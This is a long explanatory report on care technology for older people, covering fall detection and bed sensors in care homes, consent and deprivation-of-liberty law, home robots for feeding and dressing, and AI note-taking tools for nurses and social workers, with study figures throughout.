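Khanna, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia*, found only 13 relevant studies from 2015 to 2025. Six of these tested their devices only on healthy adults, including students imitating patients. Three of those six reported accuracy of 95% or more.

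Falls are harder to detect in real bedrooms. Kamo and colleagues recorded seven residents of a Japanese home for people with Parkinson's disease and related disorders, and two researchers watched the recordings to count the falls. The developers updated the software after the first four residents. The false alarm figures in the table are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| | First four residents, original software | Last three residents, updated software |
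| --- | --- | --- |
| Days of recording | 122 | 145 |
| Real falls | 40 | 34 |
| Falls the camera detected | 16 | 23 |
| Falls the camera missed | 24 | 11 |
| False alarms | 15 | 32 |
| Falls that staff reported | 11 | 10 |

The updated software caught about two-thirds of falls, up from two-fifths, but false alarms rose from one per resident every eight days to one every four or five days. Some of the change may be because the residents were different people. At the higher rate, a home with 60 similar residents would get about 13 false alarms a day.

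The camera did much better than the staff, who reported only 21 of the 74 falls. This complicates most research on falls, because a home that starts detecting falls properly will probably record more of them even if its residents fall less often.

### A night of warnings

A fall alarm comes too late to prevent the fall. To prevent falls, staff need a warning when someone starts to get up, but people get up far more often than they fall, so most of these warnings would come when the person was not about to fall.

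Eichenbrenner and colleagues counted these warnings on a ward in Basel that treats up to 12 older patients with delirium, a state of acute confusion that usually passes. Patients got a floor mat or radar, depending on which room was free. The median was two warnings per patient per night, so a full ward of typical patients would produce 24 a night, or one every 20 minutes over eight hours.

That figure underestimates the total, because a few patients set off many warnings, in one case 124 in a day. The average with radar was 9.8 warnings per patient per day. If two-fifths of them came at night, as the medians for the three shifts suggest, the ward would have had 12 × 9.8 × 0.4 ≈ 47 warnings a night, or one every ten minutes. With floor mats it would have had about 59.

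Many of these warnings presumably came when the patient really was getting up, but there were about 850 radar warnings for every fall from a monitored bed. Nurses spent an average of 28 minutes per patient per day in the room after radar warnings, or five and a half hours a day for a full ward. After mat warnings, they spent about 36 minutes per patient. The ward has 22 full-time posts for its 12 patients. A nursing home with two night workers for 60 residents couldn't respond nearly as often, though its residents would probably be less restless.

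Falls from monitored beds were about half as frequent with radar as with mats, at 11.5 versus 22.6 per 1,000 patient-days. These rates are based on 12 falls with radar and 17 with mats. The study didn't assign patients at random, and the ward had helped to develop the radar. The paper's statement that falls were three to four times as common with mats comes from odds ratios in a statistical model and overstates the difference.

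### What changed in the homes

Most trials of fall detectors have not shown that the devices prevent falls. *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults* reviewed nine studies that counted falls, and only one found a significant reduction. The result from north-west England is therefore unusual. The regional health authority there put about 800 Nobi lamps into some 80 care homes, mainly in the bedrooms of residents at high risk of falling.

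At first, the lamps recorded falls without alerting anyone. Residents fell 1.85 times a month on average, and staff took 11 minutes to reach them. Once the alerts were on, falls dropped to 1.28 a month and the response time to three minutes. Leaving the alerts off left nobody worse off than they would have been without a lamp, but people agreeing to such a trial should know that the device may detect their fall without alerting anyone.

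The faster response is easy to believe. The drop in falls is less certain, because people chosen for their high risk often fall less later on, even without any intervention. Still, the lamps could plausibly have reduced falls, because staff could play back the images, see what someone had tripped over, and move the furniture. The evaluation also estimated a 23% reduction in ambulance call-outs compared with homes without lamps, which is a stronger design. Staff used the images to judge whether a resident needed to go to hospital, so a resident who chooses "no image" probably loses some of the benefit.

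An earlier trial in eight bedrooms had reported 84% fewer falls, so the effect was much smaller at larger scale. The same authority had also tried cheaper radar sensors, but staff said these caused so many false alarms that the extra work outweighed the benefit.

Bayen and colleagues, some of whom worked for the company that makes the system, tested AI cameras in six Californian homes for people with dementia. The average wait for help after a fall dropped from 35 minutes to seven. Eight of the 26 falls in the first two months left someone on the floor for over an hour, compared with none of the 141 falls after staff began getting immediate alerts. But the average wait had already dropped to 16 minutes in the middle period, when staff only reviewed recordings once a week. Knowing how long people had been lying there may have been enough to make staff check more often. In about a third of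 the falls the researchers graded, the resident had lowered herself to the floor deliberately and safely, but an alarm would still bring staff to her room, even if she didn't want a visitor.

Neither study shows what happens to night staff. *Can Technology Use Alleviate Workforce Needs in Finnish Assisted Living Services?* (Väisänen, Karhulahti-Nordström and colleagues, 2026) compared 34 units that used night-time monitoring with 18 that didn't. Each night worker in the monitored units gave 45 minutes more direct care per shift than in the unmonitored units, but a typical monitored unit of 24 residents had about half a worker fewer.

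Whether residents gained depends on how much direct care each night worker gave without monitoring. Consider a unit without monitoring that has 1.5 night workers, and a monitored unit that has one, who gives 45 minutes more direct care than each of them. The two units provide the same total if each worker in the unmonitored unit gives 90 minutes. If they give more, residents in the monitored unit get less care in total. Across all shifts, staff spent about half their working time, or some four hours, on direct care, so the night figure could be much lower and still exceed 90 minutes. The units weren't assigned at random, and those with monitoring had residents with somewhat lower needs, who may have needed fewer staff. Finland, like Japan, now lets units that use technology employ slightly fewer people.

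### Who can agree to a camera

A person with dementia may still be able to decide about monitoring, because capacity is judged separately for each decision, at the time it is made. A woman who can no longer manage her savings may understand that a camera lets the night staff see her, and know that she would hate it, but she may not be able to follow where the recordings go. She may also lose track by evening of what she understood in the morning, so staff should ask her when she is at her best, and ask again another day.

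Researchers have handled consent in different ways. Kamo and colleagues accepted only residents who could consent for themselves, which leaves out many of the people who would end up with such a camera. In Basel, relatives consented because the patients were delirious. But delirium lifts, and a relative's consent at admission shouldn't replace the patient's own once the patient can answer. In the Californian homes, a relative or other legal representative had to agree, but the researchers also explained the camera to the residents and excluded anyone who showed any sign of refusal, spoken or not. Of the 193 residents, 66 took part.

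The Californian arrangement treats consent and objection separately. Someone who can't weigh up the risks of a camera can still show that she doesn't want it, for example by covering it with a cardigan or refusing to undress in front of it. Staff then have to work out what she is objecting to. She may feel watched, or a small light on the device may be keeping her awake, which a piece of tape might fix.

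Homes can reasonably treat her objection as final in nearly all cases, because refusing a camera seldom means going without any protection. Staff can offer radar or a mat, lower the bed, or look in more often. The hardest case is someone who objects to all of these and has already broken a hip. Even then, the home ought to show that the device would prevent another fracture before overriding the objection. The evidence for that is thin. In one hospital study, *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Video Monitoring for Inpatient Fall Prevention*, six of the 17 falls among monitored patients caused a significant injury, compared with four of 20 among the others. These numbers are too small to show that monitoring caused harm, but they give no sign that it protected patients.

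Relatives have their own reasons for agreeing to monitoring. The Lancashire evaluation lists reassurance for families among the expected benefits, and a manager in one of the Canadian homes said families were impressed that she could now tell them how quickly staff had reached someone who fell. If monitoring helps a daughter sleep better, that is a real benefit, and her mother may be glad of it. But the daughter's relief shouldn't count as evidence that her mother would have agreed to be monitored.

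### Asking early

Clara Berridge, a social work researcher at the University of Washington, has looked for a way to get people's own answers before dementia makes that difficult. In *"Let's Talk Tech" in the Algorithmic Age* (2024), she and Turner describe a widespread mistaken belief that people with mild to moderate dementia can't or don't want to take part in these decisions.

*Advance Planning for Technology Use in Dementia Care* (Berridge, Turner and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier study of people who received Meals on Wheels and the relatives who helped them most. Parents and their adult children disagreed about when and how to use location tracking, home sensors and web cameras. The children underestimated how well their parents could understand the devices, and most expected to involve them very little, so they could misjudge what their parents wanted and not find out.

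Let's Talk Tech is a web application that a person with early Alzheimer's disease and a relative work through together, with no professional present. It covers four technologies: location tracking, sensors in the home, web cameras and companion robots. It explains what each one does and its main risks and benefits, and prompts the two to talk about how they feel. The person with dementia then records whether they would want the technology, and on what conditions, such as being able to pause it. The application also offers alternatives, so that turning down a device doesn't look like turning down help. At the end it produces a summary that they can change later.

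Berridge, Turner and Liu (2022), in *Pilot Study of a Self-Administered Advance Planning Tool for Technology Use*, enrolled 33 pairs, each made up of a person with dementia and a relative, and 29 pairs finished. Afterwards, both members of the pair felt they understood the technologies better, and relatives felt readier to make decisions. According to Berridge's *Let's Talk Tech* (2024), relatives also knew more about what the person wanted, and the two agreed more closely.

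These results are encouraging, but the study had no comparison group. All but one of the pairs were couples who lived together, whereas the disagreements in the earlier study were between parents and children. A wife who has shared a bedroom with her husband for fifty years probably has less to learn about his wish for privacy than a son who lives two hours away. The pilot also couldn't show whether families would follow the summary years later, when the person had moved into a care home whose staff had never seen it. Berridge has since begun to study that problem. For *Sharing Patient Technology Preferences With Dementia Care Networks* (2025), she and others asked 15 pairs whom they would share the summary with and 32 clinicians whether they would want to receive it.

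A recorded choice can also conflict with what the person wants later. Suppose a man accepts a bedroom camera in early dementia and three years later shouts at it every night. His earlier consent isn't reason enough to keep it, because he gave it without knowing how the camera would feel to him now. The reverse case is less clear. If he had refused a camera but now wouldn't notice one, it wouldn't make him suffer, but he said in advance that he didn't want people to see him like this. That seems a good reason to respect the refusal unless his needs have changed in a way he didn't foresee.

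### Minnesota and England

Minnesota Statutes' *Electronic Monitoring in Certain Facilities* sets rules for cameras and microphones that a resident or her representative installs in her room at her own expense. The resident must consent in writing. If a medical professional finds that she currently can't understand what the monitoring involves, her representative may consent for her, but must first explain the device to her, tell her that she can decline all recording, and ask whether she wants it. If she objects, in words or otherwise, the representative can't consent. The consent form must record when she was asked, who asked her, who was there, and that she didn't object.

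A roommate must agree as well. Either resident can withdraw consent at any time or set conditions, such as having the camera turned off while she is dressing or bathing, or during a visit from a lawyer or an intimate partner. The home may not punish anyone for agreeing or refusing. Families also use these cameras to watch the staff, so a family that reasonably fears retaliation can run one for up to 14 days without telling the home, provided they notify an ombudsman and report any suspected mistreatment it records.

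England relies on its general law on mental capacity. Relatives have no automatic power to consent for an adult. Unless someone holds a power of attorney for health and welfare or a court appointment, the staff responsible for a person who lacks capacity must act in her best interests, taking account of her wishes and of less restrictive options. Further safeguards apply if her care amounts to a deprivation of liberty. In a care home, the local authority must then authorise the arrangements, and she gets a representative who can challenge them.

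From 2014, someone who lacked capacity counted as deprived of liberty if she was under continuous supervision and control and wasn't free to leave. The Supreme Court abandoned that test on 2 June 2026. Government guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), says assessors must now weigh many factors, including the type, duration and effects of the restrictions, their purpose, and whether the person objects. According to 39 Essex Chambers' summary of the judgment (2026), someone who lacks the capacity to decide about her care can still validly consent to it for the purpose of deciding whether she is deprived of liberty. She must be aware of her surroundings, have a basic understanding of her situation and be able to show that she accepts it. If there is serious doubt about whether she consents, she is treated as not having consented.

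A care home might keep its front door locked and fit a woman's bed with a sensor, so that a care worker comes and walks her back to bed every time she gets up. Under the old test, the sensor would have been evidence of continuous supervision, and she would probably have had an outside review. Under the new test, she may not get a review if she seems content. If she pushes the worker away, that points towards a deprivation of liberty. If she is content some nights and angry on others, then under the guidance, the home should refer her case.

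The new approach gives her feelings more weight, but it depends on the home to read them correctly. The guidance warns that people can comply without consenting, and that sedatives or fear of being a burden can hide what someone wants. Three charities that intervened in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*. The government expects far fewer authorisations, so fewer people from outside a home will look at how it uses its sensors.

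Minnesota's law deals better than English law with a single unwanted camera, which on its own would hardly count as a deprivation of liberty in England. But Minnesota's law doesn't cover a radar or mattress sensor that records neither sound nor pictures, while English law can take any device into account as part of someone's care. Minnesota also doesn't require anyone to ask the resident again after the first time. A home in either place could ask the resident Minnesota's question about every device, whoever installed it, and repeat it every few months.

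### Getting up at night

The best argument for monitoring is what it can replace. Homes with more sensors in the Japanese panel study restrained people less often. On the Basel ward, the staff ruled out physical restraints because patients needed to move in order to recover, and the warnings helped them to let confused people get up. (The ward's doors still need a badge, partly to stop patients wandering off.)

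Night checks are a smaller intrusion, but they happen to nearly everyone. A nurse in one of the Canadian homes recalled opening doors every hour to see whether residents were breathing, and sometimes shaking them to be sure. *Sleep in Residential Aged Care* reports that one resident told the Australian royal commission on aged care they couldn't get to sleep after a check at 11 pm. Care workers in Finland said residents slept more calmly once the rounds were less frequent, and Swedish staff in *Experiences of using surveillance cameras as a monitoring solution at nursing homes* said much the same about cameras. These are staff impressions, but fewer interruptions are unlikely to make people sleep worse.

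The same devices can also keep someone in bed. If a care worker arrives each time a resident sits up and tells her to lie down again, she is about as confined as she would be with a bed rail. A home can check for this by looking at how often staff respond to a warning by helping the person to the toilet or walking with her, and how often they just put her back to bed. Sleep data can also lead to restraint through medication. Poor sleep is worth treating, but sedating someone also keeps him in bed. One Canadian manager described using a resident's sleep scores to tell a doctor that the resident's dose of risperidone, an antipsychotic, wasn't enough.

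Staff interviewed for *How do care home staff use non-pharmacological strategies to manage sleep disturbances* said residents were often in pain at night or needed the toilet. A bed sensor may not show this, since a person in pain may lie still. It is therefore safer to stop night-time checks only for people who sleep soundly than to stop them for everyone.

A home that replaces its rounds with sensors also depends on its Wi-Fi. In the Canadian study, the sensors sent an update every minute and overloaded a slow network, so alerts arrived late. Cleaners also knocked the devices out of place when they moved the beds. Only 54% of the staff surveyed said they trusted the notifications. A home needs enough staff on duty to resume rounds when the system fails, which is difficult if it has already used the sensors to justify a smaller night shift.

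## Robots that give physical help at home

A bed sensor can only alert a carer, and in a private home there may be nobody to alert. Brenda and Brian Marquis, a couple in Durham, New Hampshire, couldn't find enough home care workers, so Brenda wrote to a robotics professor at the nearby university to ask about robot dogs. *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press report from June, describes the robot they got instead, a wheeled machine with a screen for a face. Some people have likened it to a coat rack, and the couple call it Robbie.

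Brian, 59, has dementia and has lived with a brain injury since a car crash in 2012. Brenda, also 59, uses a motorised wheelchair. Several times a day the robot rolls out of its charging station and asks Brian, for example, whether he wants to exercise. If he says yes, it plays a workout video. It also prompts him to eat lunch, drink water, take his medicine and start his evening routine, and it reminds him to wash once he has gone into the bathroom.

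The robot is a Stretch 4, made by the Californian company Hello Robot, and a University of New Hampshire laboratory runs it with money from the National Institute on Aging. The usual version has an arm that can fetch a water bottle and hold it while someone drinks through a straw. But nearly everything in Brian's programmed routine, which the couple keep posted on their wall, is a reminder. For example, the robot reminds him to wash his face and armpits himself, which he had been forgetting to do, and he says this "set me free almost".

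Brenda says the robot saves her hours of work a day. She used to have groceries delivered because she was afraid to leave Brian for long, and now she goes to the shop. Her estimate is plausible because much of her work was staying nearby and remembering what came next. A robot can free more of a carer's time by taking over an afternoon of waiting than ten minutes of lifting.

Brenda also says that Robbie will take care of Brian if she goes out to play mahjong, which is asking too much of the robot. An August 2026 article about the couple on the Taiwanese site yam News says the robot can't take over judging symptoms, changing medicines or handling emergencies. If Brian chokes while Brenda is out, he needs a person to help him. The experience of one enthusiastic couple also can't show how other households would manage, or how these two would cope if the funding stopped.

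### Feeding, fetching and dressing

Feeding has the longest record of any physical task. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, by Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, traces it back to the 1970s, when researchers tried trained capuchin monkeys and a pedal-controlled spoon. Companies have since sold several table-mounted feeding robots but discontinued most of them, possibly because the robots moved in fixed ways that dropped food and strained people's necks.

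The same researchers, most of them at the University of Washington, built an arm that uses a camera to locate food. The user taps a piece of food on the camera image, and software outlines it. The arm spears the piece with a fork and waits until the user is ready, then finds their face and brings the fork to their mouth.

Six people who normally need help to eat each used a robot arm to eat a meal in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room. The arm picked up food on 65% to 88% of attempts, depending on the person. Earlier work had suggested that about 80% is good enough for practical use. The arm then delivered nearly every bite correctly. Researchers cut up the food and had to step in between one and ten times at each meal.

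The arm is slow. A typical bite took between one minute and almost two and a half, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. One man ate 30 bites in 57 minutes. At half a minute a bite, a carer could have fed him in 15 minutes, so the robot would save the carer time only if setting it up, watching it and cleaning it took less than 15 minutes in total.

One of the six, Jonathan Ko, then used the arm at home for five days and fed himself all ten meals. At half of them the robot picked up at least 80% of the bites without his help, and at the others he steered it more himself. Reflections on his forehead confused the face detector, so a carer put a cap on him. He could eat while watching television or while his carer did the laundry, but not while working, because the robot needed his attention.

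*FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) presents a feeding system that also gives drinks and wipes the user's mouth. Two disabled people who had helped to develop it used it at home for five days, according to *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira, 2026). The same paper describes a trial in which 11 older adults gave a feeding robot spoken instructions through a language model. The robot responded slowly, and ambiguous instructions made it do things the users hadn't intended.

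When robots fetch things or do small personal tasks, the user has mostly had to steer them. Henry Evans, who has quadriplegia, learned to control an earlier Stretch robot with small head movements. By the end of its stay in his home, he was using it to scratch his head and feed himself, according to the University of Illinois' *Home is where the robot is*. He had already fed himself at home with another robot, described in *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019). Nanavati and her co-authors put that robot's price at about $400,000.

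Dressing is further behind. In *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (2025), a robot pulled a sleeve onto 12 people aged 21 to 39 while they moved their arms, partly to imitate tremors and shifts in posture. Over 168 trials, the sleeve covered 85% of the arm on average. The robot started each trial already holding the garment, and one sleeve could take 80 seconds. *Bimanual Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025) reports that one-armed robots often fail with tight clothes, and its own two-armed method assumes that the person keeps still. An older person with a stiff shoulder may be unable to move an arm to where either robot needs it.

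A device in SOMPO Care's trial has already turned people in bed, but in a care home with staff nearby. The table shows the progress of several machines for home use. The prices of the feeding machines are approximate figures from the Washington team.

| Machine | Physical help | Price | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obi | Feeds from a set of bowls | $8,625 | On sale |
| Neater Eater | Feeds from a table-mounted arm | $6,500 | On sale |
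| Washington feeding arm | Feeds with a fork, using cameras | $50,000 | Research, with free designs and software |
| Stretch 4 | Fetches things and holds a drink | $29,950 | On sale, but home help is only in small trials |
| Dressing arm | Pulls on one sleeve | Not for sale | Laboratory |

Hello Robot publishes a price for its Stretch 4 robot, but individuals can't yet buy one directly, according to the company's home assistance page, as cited by yam News. Home use is limited to a small trial with engineers and occupational therapists. In June, O'Brien judged that humanoid robots were still far from useful in most homes, and that one could injure a frail person if it tripped and fell.

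Simpler equipment is reaching homes faster. In July 2026 Taiwan began renting out care devices through its public long-term care scheme. The first list has 17 products for moving about, bathing, using the toilet, care in bed and safety monitoring. An assessor must confirm that a device suits the person before they can rent it.

### Control over one's own help

For a long time, Tyler Schrenk, who was paralysed and worked on the Washington arm until his death, let only his mother feed him. He was so uncomfortable with other people doing it that he would go without eating. He said that with a robot, "it would be me feeding me".

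Disability activists have argued for something similar since the independent living movement took shape in Berkeley, California, around 1970. To them, a person is independent if she controls what help she gets, when it comes, how it is done and who gives it, whereas people usually use the word for someone who does things for herself. By the activists' definition, a woman who can't do up a button but tells her assistant when and how to dress her is more independent than a nursing home resident who can lift her own fork but eats when and what the home decides.

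If independence means control, people can need help without losing their dignity. They may well lose it when they have to wait for a stranger and then fit in with how the stranger does things. A machine that washes or feeds on command has no other clients to see, so it could leave a person with more dignity than a carer would. *Does Humanness Matter?* (Mihailov and Wangmo, 2025) quotes someone who might prefer a feeding robot to a nurse because "I would be in control when the spoon comes". It also retells the story of a 92-year-old woman in a nursing home who said she had lost her dignity because she had to wait for someone to change her diapers.

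The Washington trial gives this argument some support. Users rated the robot above their carers for letting them get the next bite when they wanted it, choose what it was, and feel independent. Ko was willing to take three times as long to eat because he wouldn't be frustrated by how somebody else was doing it. He also imagined taking a bite every half hour while he worked, without feeling guilty about keeping someone waiting.

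But the movement campaigned mainly for money to hire and direct human assistants, and its argument supports whatever gives the person the most control. A good assistant who takes instructions is faster than any of these robots and can serve Ko the ramen he likes, which is difficult with the arm. He didn't want to use the arm for every meal. The case for a machine is much stronger when the alternative is a rushed visit at a time the agency chose.

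Brian's robot fits the argument less well, because it prompts him and he responds. The routine can still be his own if he helped choose it and can say no to the robot. One older person in Mihailov and Wangmo's study saw no need for a robot to advise her to move more, since she could decide that herself.

### When the wash is the only visit

However, bodily care is often a person's main human contact. For someone who lives alone and rarely goes out, the care worker who washes her may be the only person who touches her all day. Meals matter in the same way. *A Community-Centered Design Framework*, based on research with five potential users, five carers and fifteen experts, treats feeding as a service built on relationships, because a meal is much more than nourishment. *The concept of social dignity as a yardstick to delimit ethical use* quotes the philosophers Robert and Linda Sparrow, who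 suspect that robots will "inevitably be used to replace human staff", whatever their designers intend.

Mihailov and Wangmo answer that such arguments show that emotional neglect is wrong, which nobody disputes, but not that every reduction in contact is harmful. People need a certain amount of contact, but those who get more than that can do with less. Some contact is also bad, because carers get tired and irritable and judge the people they look after. *Ethical perceptions towards real-world use of companion robots with older people* similarly suggests that a small loss of contact might be acceptable if robots relieved the strain on carers and the remaining care improved.

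That answer is correct but incomplete, because people who live alone and need someone to wash them are probably close to the minimum already. For them, it matters most whether the carer still visits once a machine does the washing. Ko's carers stayed, and one watched the film with him as he ate, refilled his plate and handed him napkins. But an agency that pays for a 30-minute visit to wash someone could easily cancel it once a machine does the job, and the person would lose the conversation too. If a public scheme pays for washing robots, it should keep funding the visit and let the person decide how to use the time.

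### Which tasks people would hand over

Mihailov and Wangmo drew on interviews with 27 older people, 23 professional carers and 17 family carers in German-speaking Switzerland. The interviewers used Pepper, a small humanoid robot, as their example. Most participants were willing to have a robot as a servant to do the laundry or bring food and pills, but they wanted a person for warmth and for conversation about feelings.

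Older people disagreed about whether robots should give intimate care. One was happy for a robot to bring tablets but didn't want it handling "the personal things". Another would rather have a robot bathe her, because so many carers had seen her undressed. A relative pointed out that shame lasts into advanced dementia, especially for men being washed by women, and wondered why the robot Pepper shouldn't lather someone's back.

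Pepper can't wash anyone, so these people were judging an imagined robot. The woman might change her mind after one cold, slow robot bath, and the person who refused might come to accept a good one. Still, the interviews show that no list of tasks can settle the matter for everyone, because some people most want to give a robot the very task that others most want to keep for humans.

Carers have yet another view of the tasks. For *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (Londoño, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), 298 healthcare workers in the United States, Mexico and Chile watched videos of four robots and rated them from 1 to 7.

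| Robot | Useful in my job, US | Useful in my job, Mexico and Chile | Overall, US | Overall, Mexico and Chile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delivers supplies | 5.0 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| Helps patients into bed | 4.7 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| Monitors vital signs | 5.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 | 6.1 |
| Helps patients walk | 4.8 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 6.6 |

The carers rated the robot that helps patients into bed the least useful, but only by a small margin, and its rating was still well above the midpoint. One carer complained that it was slow and had to be watched the whole time, much as Sakura's staff disliked having to fetch and steer Hug. The best-liked robot overall was an exoskeleton that helps patients stand and walk for themselves again.

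Londoño and colleagues conclude that carers prefer robots for logistical and physical work over tasks that need close personal interaction. But none of the four robots in the study washed, fed or comforted anyone, so the ratings can't show which personal tasks carers would give to a robot. The carers also rated the robots by imagining them in their own jobs. They can judge whether a robot would help them at work, but not whether a patient would feel less ashamed being helped in the shower by a robot than by a person.

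### Agreeing to each touch

Someone who agrees to use a feeding robot hasn't agreed to every forkful, because she may cough, change her mind or turn to answer a friend while the fork is on its way. The Washington arm waits for her to press a button before each stage, and she can pause it or send it back at any time.

Pressing buttons all through dinner is tiring, so the arm also has an automatic setting, in which it moves to the mouth once it detects a face at about the right distance. But a face in view is weak evidence that someone wants to eat. *WAFFLE* (2025) instead uses wearable sensors to estimate when to offer the next bite. That may be better than detecting a face, but it is still a guess about what she wants, so she needs an easy way to refuse.

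People must be able to refuse a robot's help while it is giving it. Two of the six Washington users controlled the arm by voice or with a mouth joystick, and they couldn't use either while chewing. All six had a separate emergency button within reach. Anyone who can't press a button needs another way to signal refusal, and carers should test that it works when the person's mouth is full and the robot's arm is in the way.

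The dressing robot stopped if the participant asked it to, or if it pulled with more than 18 newtons, roughly the weight of a two-litre bottle of water. A force limit can prevent some injuries, but a frightened person may go rigid without pulling. If someone can no longer consent to a robot wash because of dementia, the robot should stop and call a person when she pulls away, cries out or stiffens. Carers in the three-country survey were wary of using robots with psychiatric patients and children because patients who don't understand what the machine is may panic and get hurt.

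### Who answers for an injury

Because a fork near someone's eyes is dangerous, the Washington arm stops if it meets more than one newton of force, about the weight of a small apple, as it approaches the face, or if its safety program sends no signal for half a second. Ko and four of the five invited participants felt confident that they would stay safe, though Ko still wouldn't let the arm approach on its own in bad light. A spoon has no sharp points, but Srinivasa, one of the lab's leaders, and his co-authors found that switching to one made the system more sensitive to spills.

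Londoño's carers asked repeatedly who would be to blame for an injury, and named the nurse, the therapist, the hospital, the manufacturer and the programmer. At home, even more people could be to blame. Ko changed the arm's resting position so that a single movement would bring the fork to his mouth. If the arm had hurt him, the cause might have been his setting, the software that allowed it, or a camera mount that had broken in transit.

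Control over a robot makes it worth having, but also makes the user partly responsible for what it does. Many disabled people would accept that responsibility, and activists have long defended a "dignity of risk", the right to take the chances other adults take. But holding users responsible is fair only if they understood the setting they chose and the maker had ruled out the most dangerous ones. A supplier shouldn't be able to blame a faulty brake on customisation, and a relative shouldn't become liable merely for leaving the user alone with the robot. Before a robot arrives, a written agreement should say who maintains it, who may change its settings, who responds when it fails, and whose insurance pays.

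### The person behind the robot

When a robot can't manage a task alone, a person somewhere else can steer it. This could bring useful help into homes well before robots can work there unaided. Hospitals are trying it too. Digital Journal's *'Alter-Ego'* (2026) describes a 1.2-metre robot in an Italian hospital that fetches water for patients and can stand in for a doctor working remotely.

Evans steers his own robot, so he controls what its camera sees. A remote employee looking through the same camera would see his bedroom, his medicines and whoever was visiting. Even without an operator, Brian's robot combines its cameras with sensors around the apartment to work out who is in the room, so it also observes Brenda and any care worker who comes.

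Researchers sometimes have a hidden person control a robot that appears to act alone, a method called Wizard of Oz. In focus groups about a robot for group therapy with people who have dementia, participants raised this as a form of deception (*What helps, what hinders?*). Someone getting help at home may undress in front of such a robot without knowing that a person is controlling it.

Remote control therefore undermines one of the best reasons for a robot wash. The Swiss woman who was tired of so many carers seeing her naked would gain nothing from a robot if a different operator watched her through it each morning. Before she agrees to use the robot, she should know whether anyone can ever see through it or steer it. The operator should announce themselves each time and wait for her answer, and should get no picture during washing unless she asks for help. She might agree in advance that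 an operator may look in if she has fallen and doesn't respond.

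## AI note-taking for nurses and social workers

Care workers have to write notes after washing someone, and social workers after visiting a family. Staff seem readier to hand over this part of care than any other, and it is where automation should be most able to free them. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites studies across many occupations in which workers wanted to keep tasks that involve judgement or contact with people, but were more willing to let AI do repetitive computer work.

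British social workers have a great deal of paperwork. Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, cite an estimate that text-based work takes up at least 68% of their time. Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*, puts their face-to-face contact with the people they help at only about 20% of the week. In Dumfries and Galloway, a rural Scottish council, children's social workers were doing nine unpaid hours a week on average, and administration took about a third of their time. Their director, Stephen Morgan, gave these figures in a 2026 webinar, CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*

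### From a recording to a case note

Morgan's staff use Magic Notes, made by Beam. The social worker puts her phone on the table and records the conversation. Speech recognition transcribes the recording, and a language model uses the transcript to fill in a template she has chosen, such as a case note or supervision record. She edits the draft and copies it into the council's system herself.

The template affects what goes into the draft. Morgan says the template for general meetings keeps remarks about the weather and football, while the one for formal supervision leaves them out. His council also gave Beam 10 to 20 anonymised examples of good records to work from, because he thinks a generic template is more likely to produce stigmatising language.

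Other tools take dictation. A German company makes voize for nurses, who tell their phones what they have done. The software sorts this into the right parts of the resident's record for the nurse to approve. Some social workers also dictate their notes to recording tools as they drive back from a visit.

Speech recognition can get a name wrong, especially in a hospital or a noisy family home. Even if the transcript is right, the language model can leave out something important or add something plausible that nobody said. The worker has to check the names, look for invented statements and notice what is missing. Comparing the note with the transcript is the thorough way, but an hour of talk is about 9,000 words, which take more than half an hour to read. Most people will probably check the note against their memory instead, which should catch a dramatic invention more easily than a wrong date.

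### The 2025 trials

The best evidence on how AI note-taking affects staff time comes from two randomised trials in American outpatient clinics. The trials studied doctors and similar clinicians but included no care-home staff or social workers.

For *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac and colleagues randomly divided 238 doctors into three groups. One group got Microsoft's DAX Copilot, another got Nabla, and the third worked as usual. Over two months, doctors with Nabla cut their time on notes by 9.5% compared with the third group, or 23 seconds a note according to EMARKETER's *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study*. DAX saved five seconds, which could easily be chance. Doctors used the tools in only about a third of visits. If Nabla's whole saving came from the visits where doctors used it, it saved roughly 78 seconds in each.

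The doctors also felt better. On a questionnaire about burnout, stress and working conditions, scored from 10 to 50, both groups with AI improved by nearly three points relative to the control group. Work exhaustion, scored from 0 to 4, fell by 0.32 with DAX and 0.23 with Nabla, though the Nabla result was just short of statistical significance. DAX saved almost no time, so the relief probably came from something else. Doctors may find it less tiring to listen without typing, or they may have felt better because they knew they had a new tool and expected it to help. Doctors in both AI groups also reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally".

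*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a 24-week trial with 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin's health system. All of them eventually got a tool called Abridge, but they were randomly assigned to start in week 1, 7 or 13, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026) reports that burnout fell by 20% and time spent on notes by 21 minutes a day. Burnout fell by 0.44 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Professional fulfilment rose slightly, but not enough to meet the trial's threshold for significance.

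Clinicians also appeared to do 30 minutes less work outside working hours, but a few extreme values produced much of that result. Without the highest 3% of observations, the saving shrank to about 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant. The time saved on notes held up under a similar check. The trial accepted only clinicians who were willing to use the tool, so reluctant staff might gain less.

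A larger study across several American health systems, published in JAMA, found smaller savings. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* reports that clinicians spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the electronic record for every eight hours of scheduled appointments. In Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*, the senior author says that savings this small are unlikely to fully explain the fall in burnout found in earlier studies.

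### Fifteen minutes a shift in German care homes

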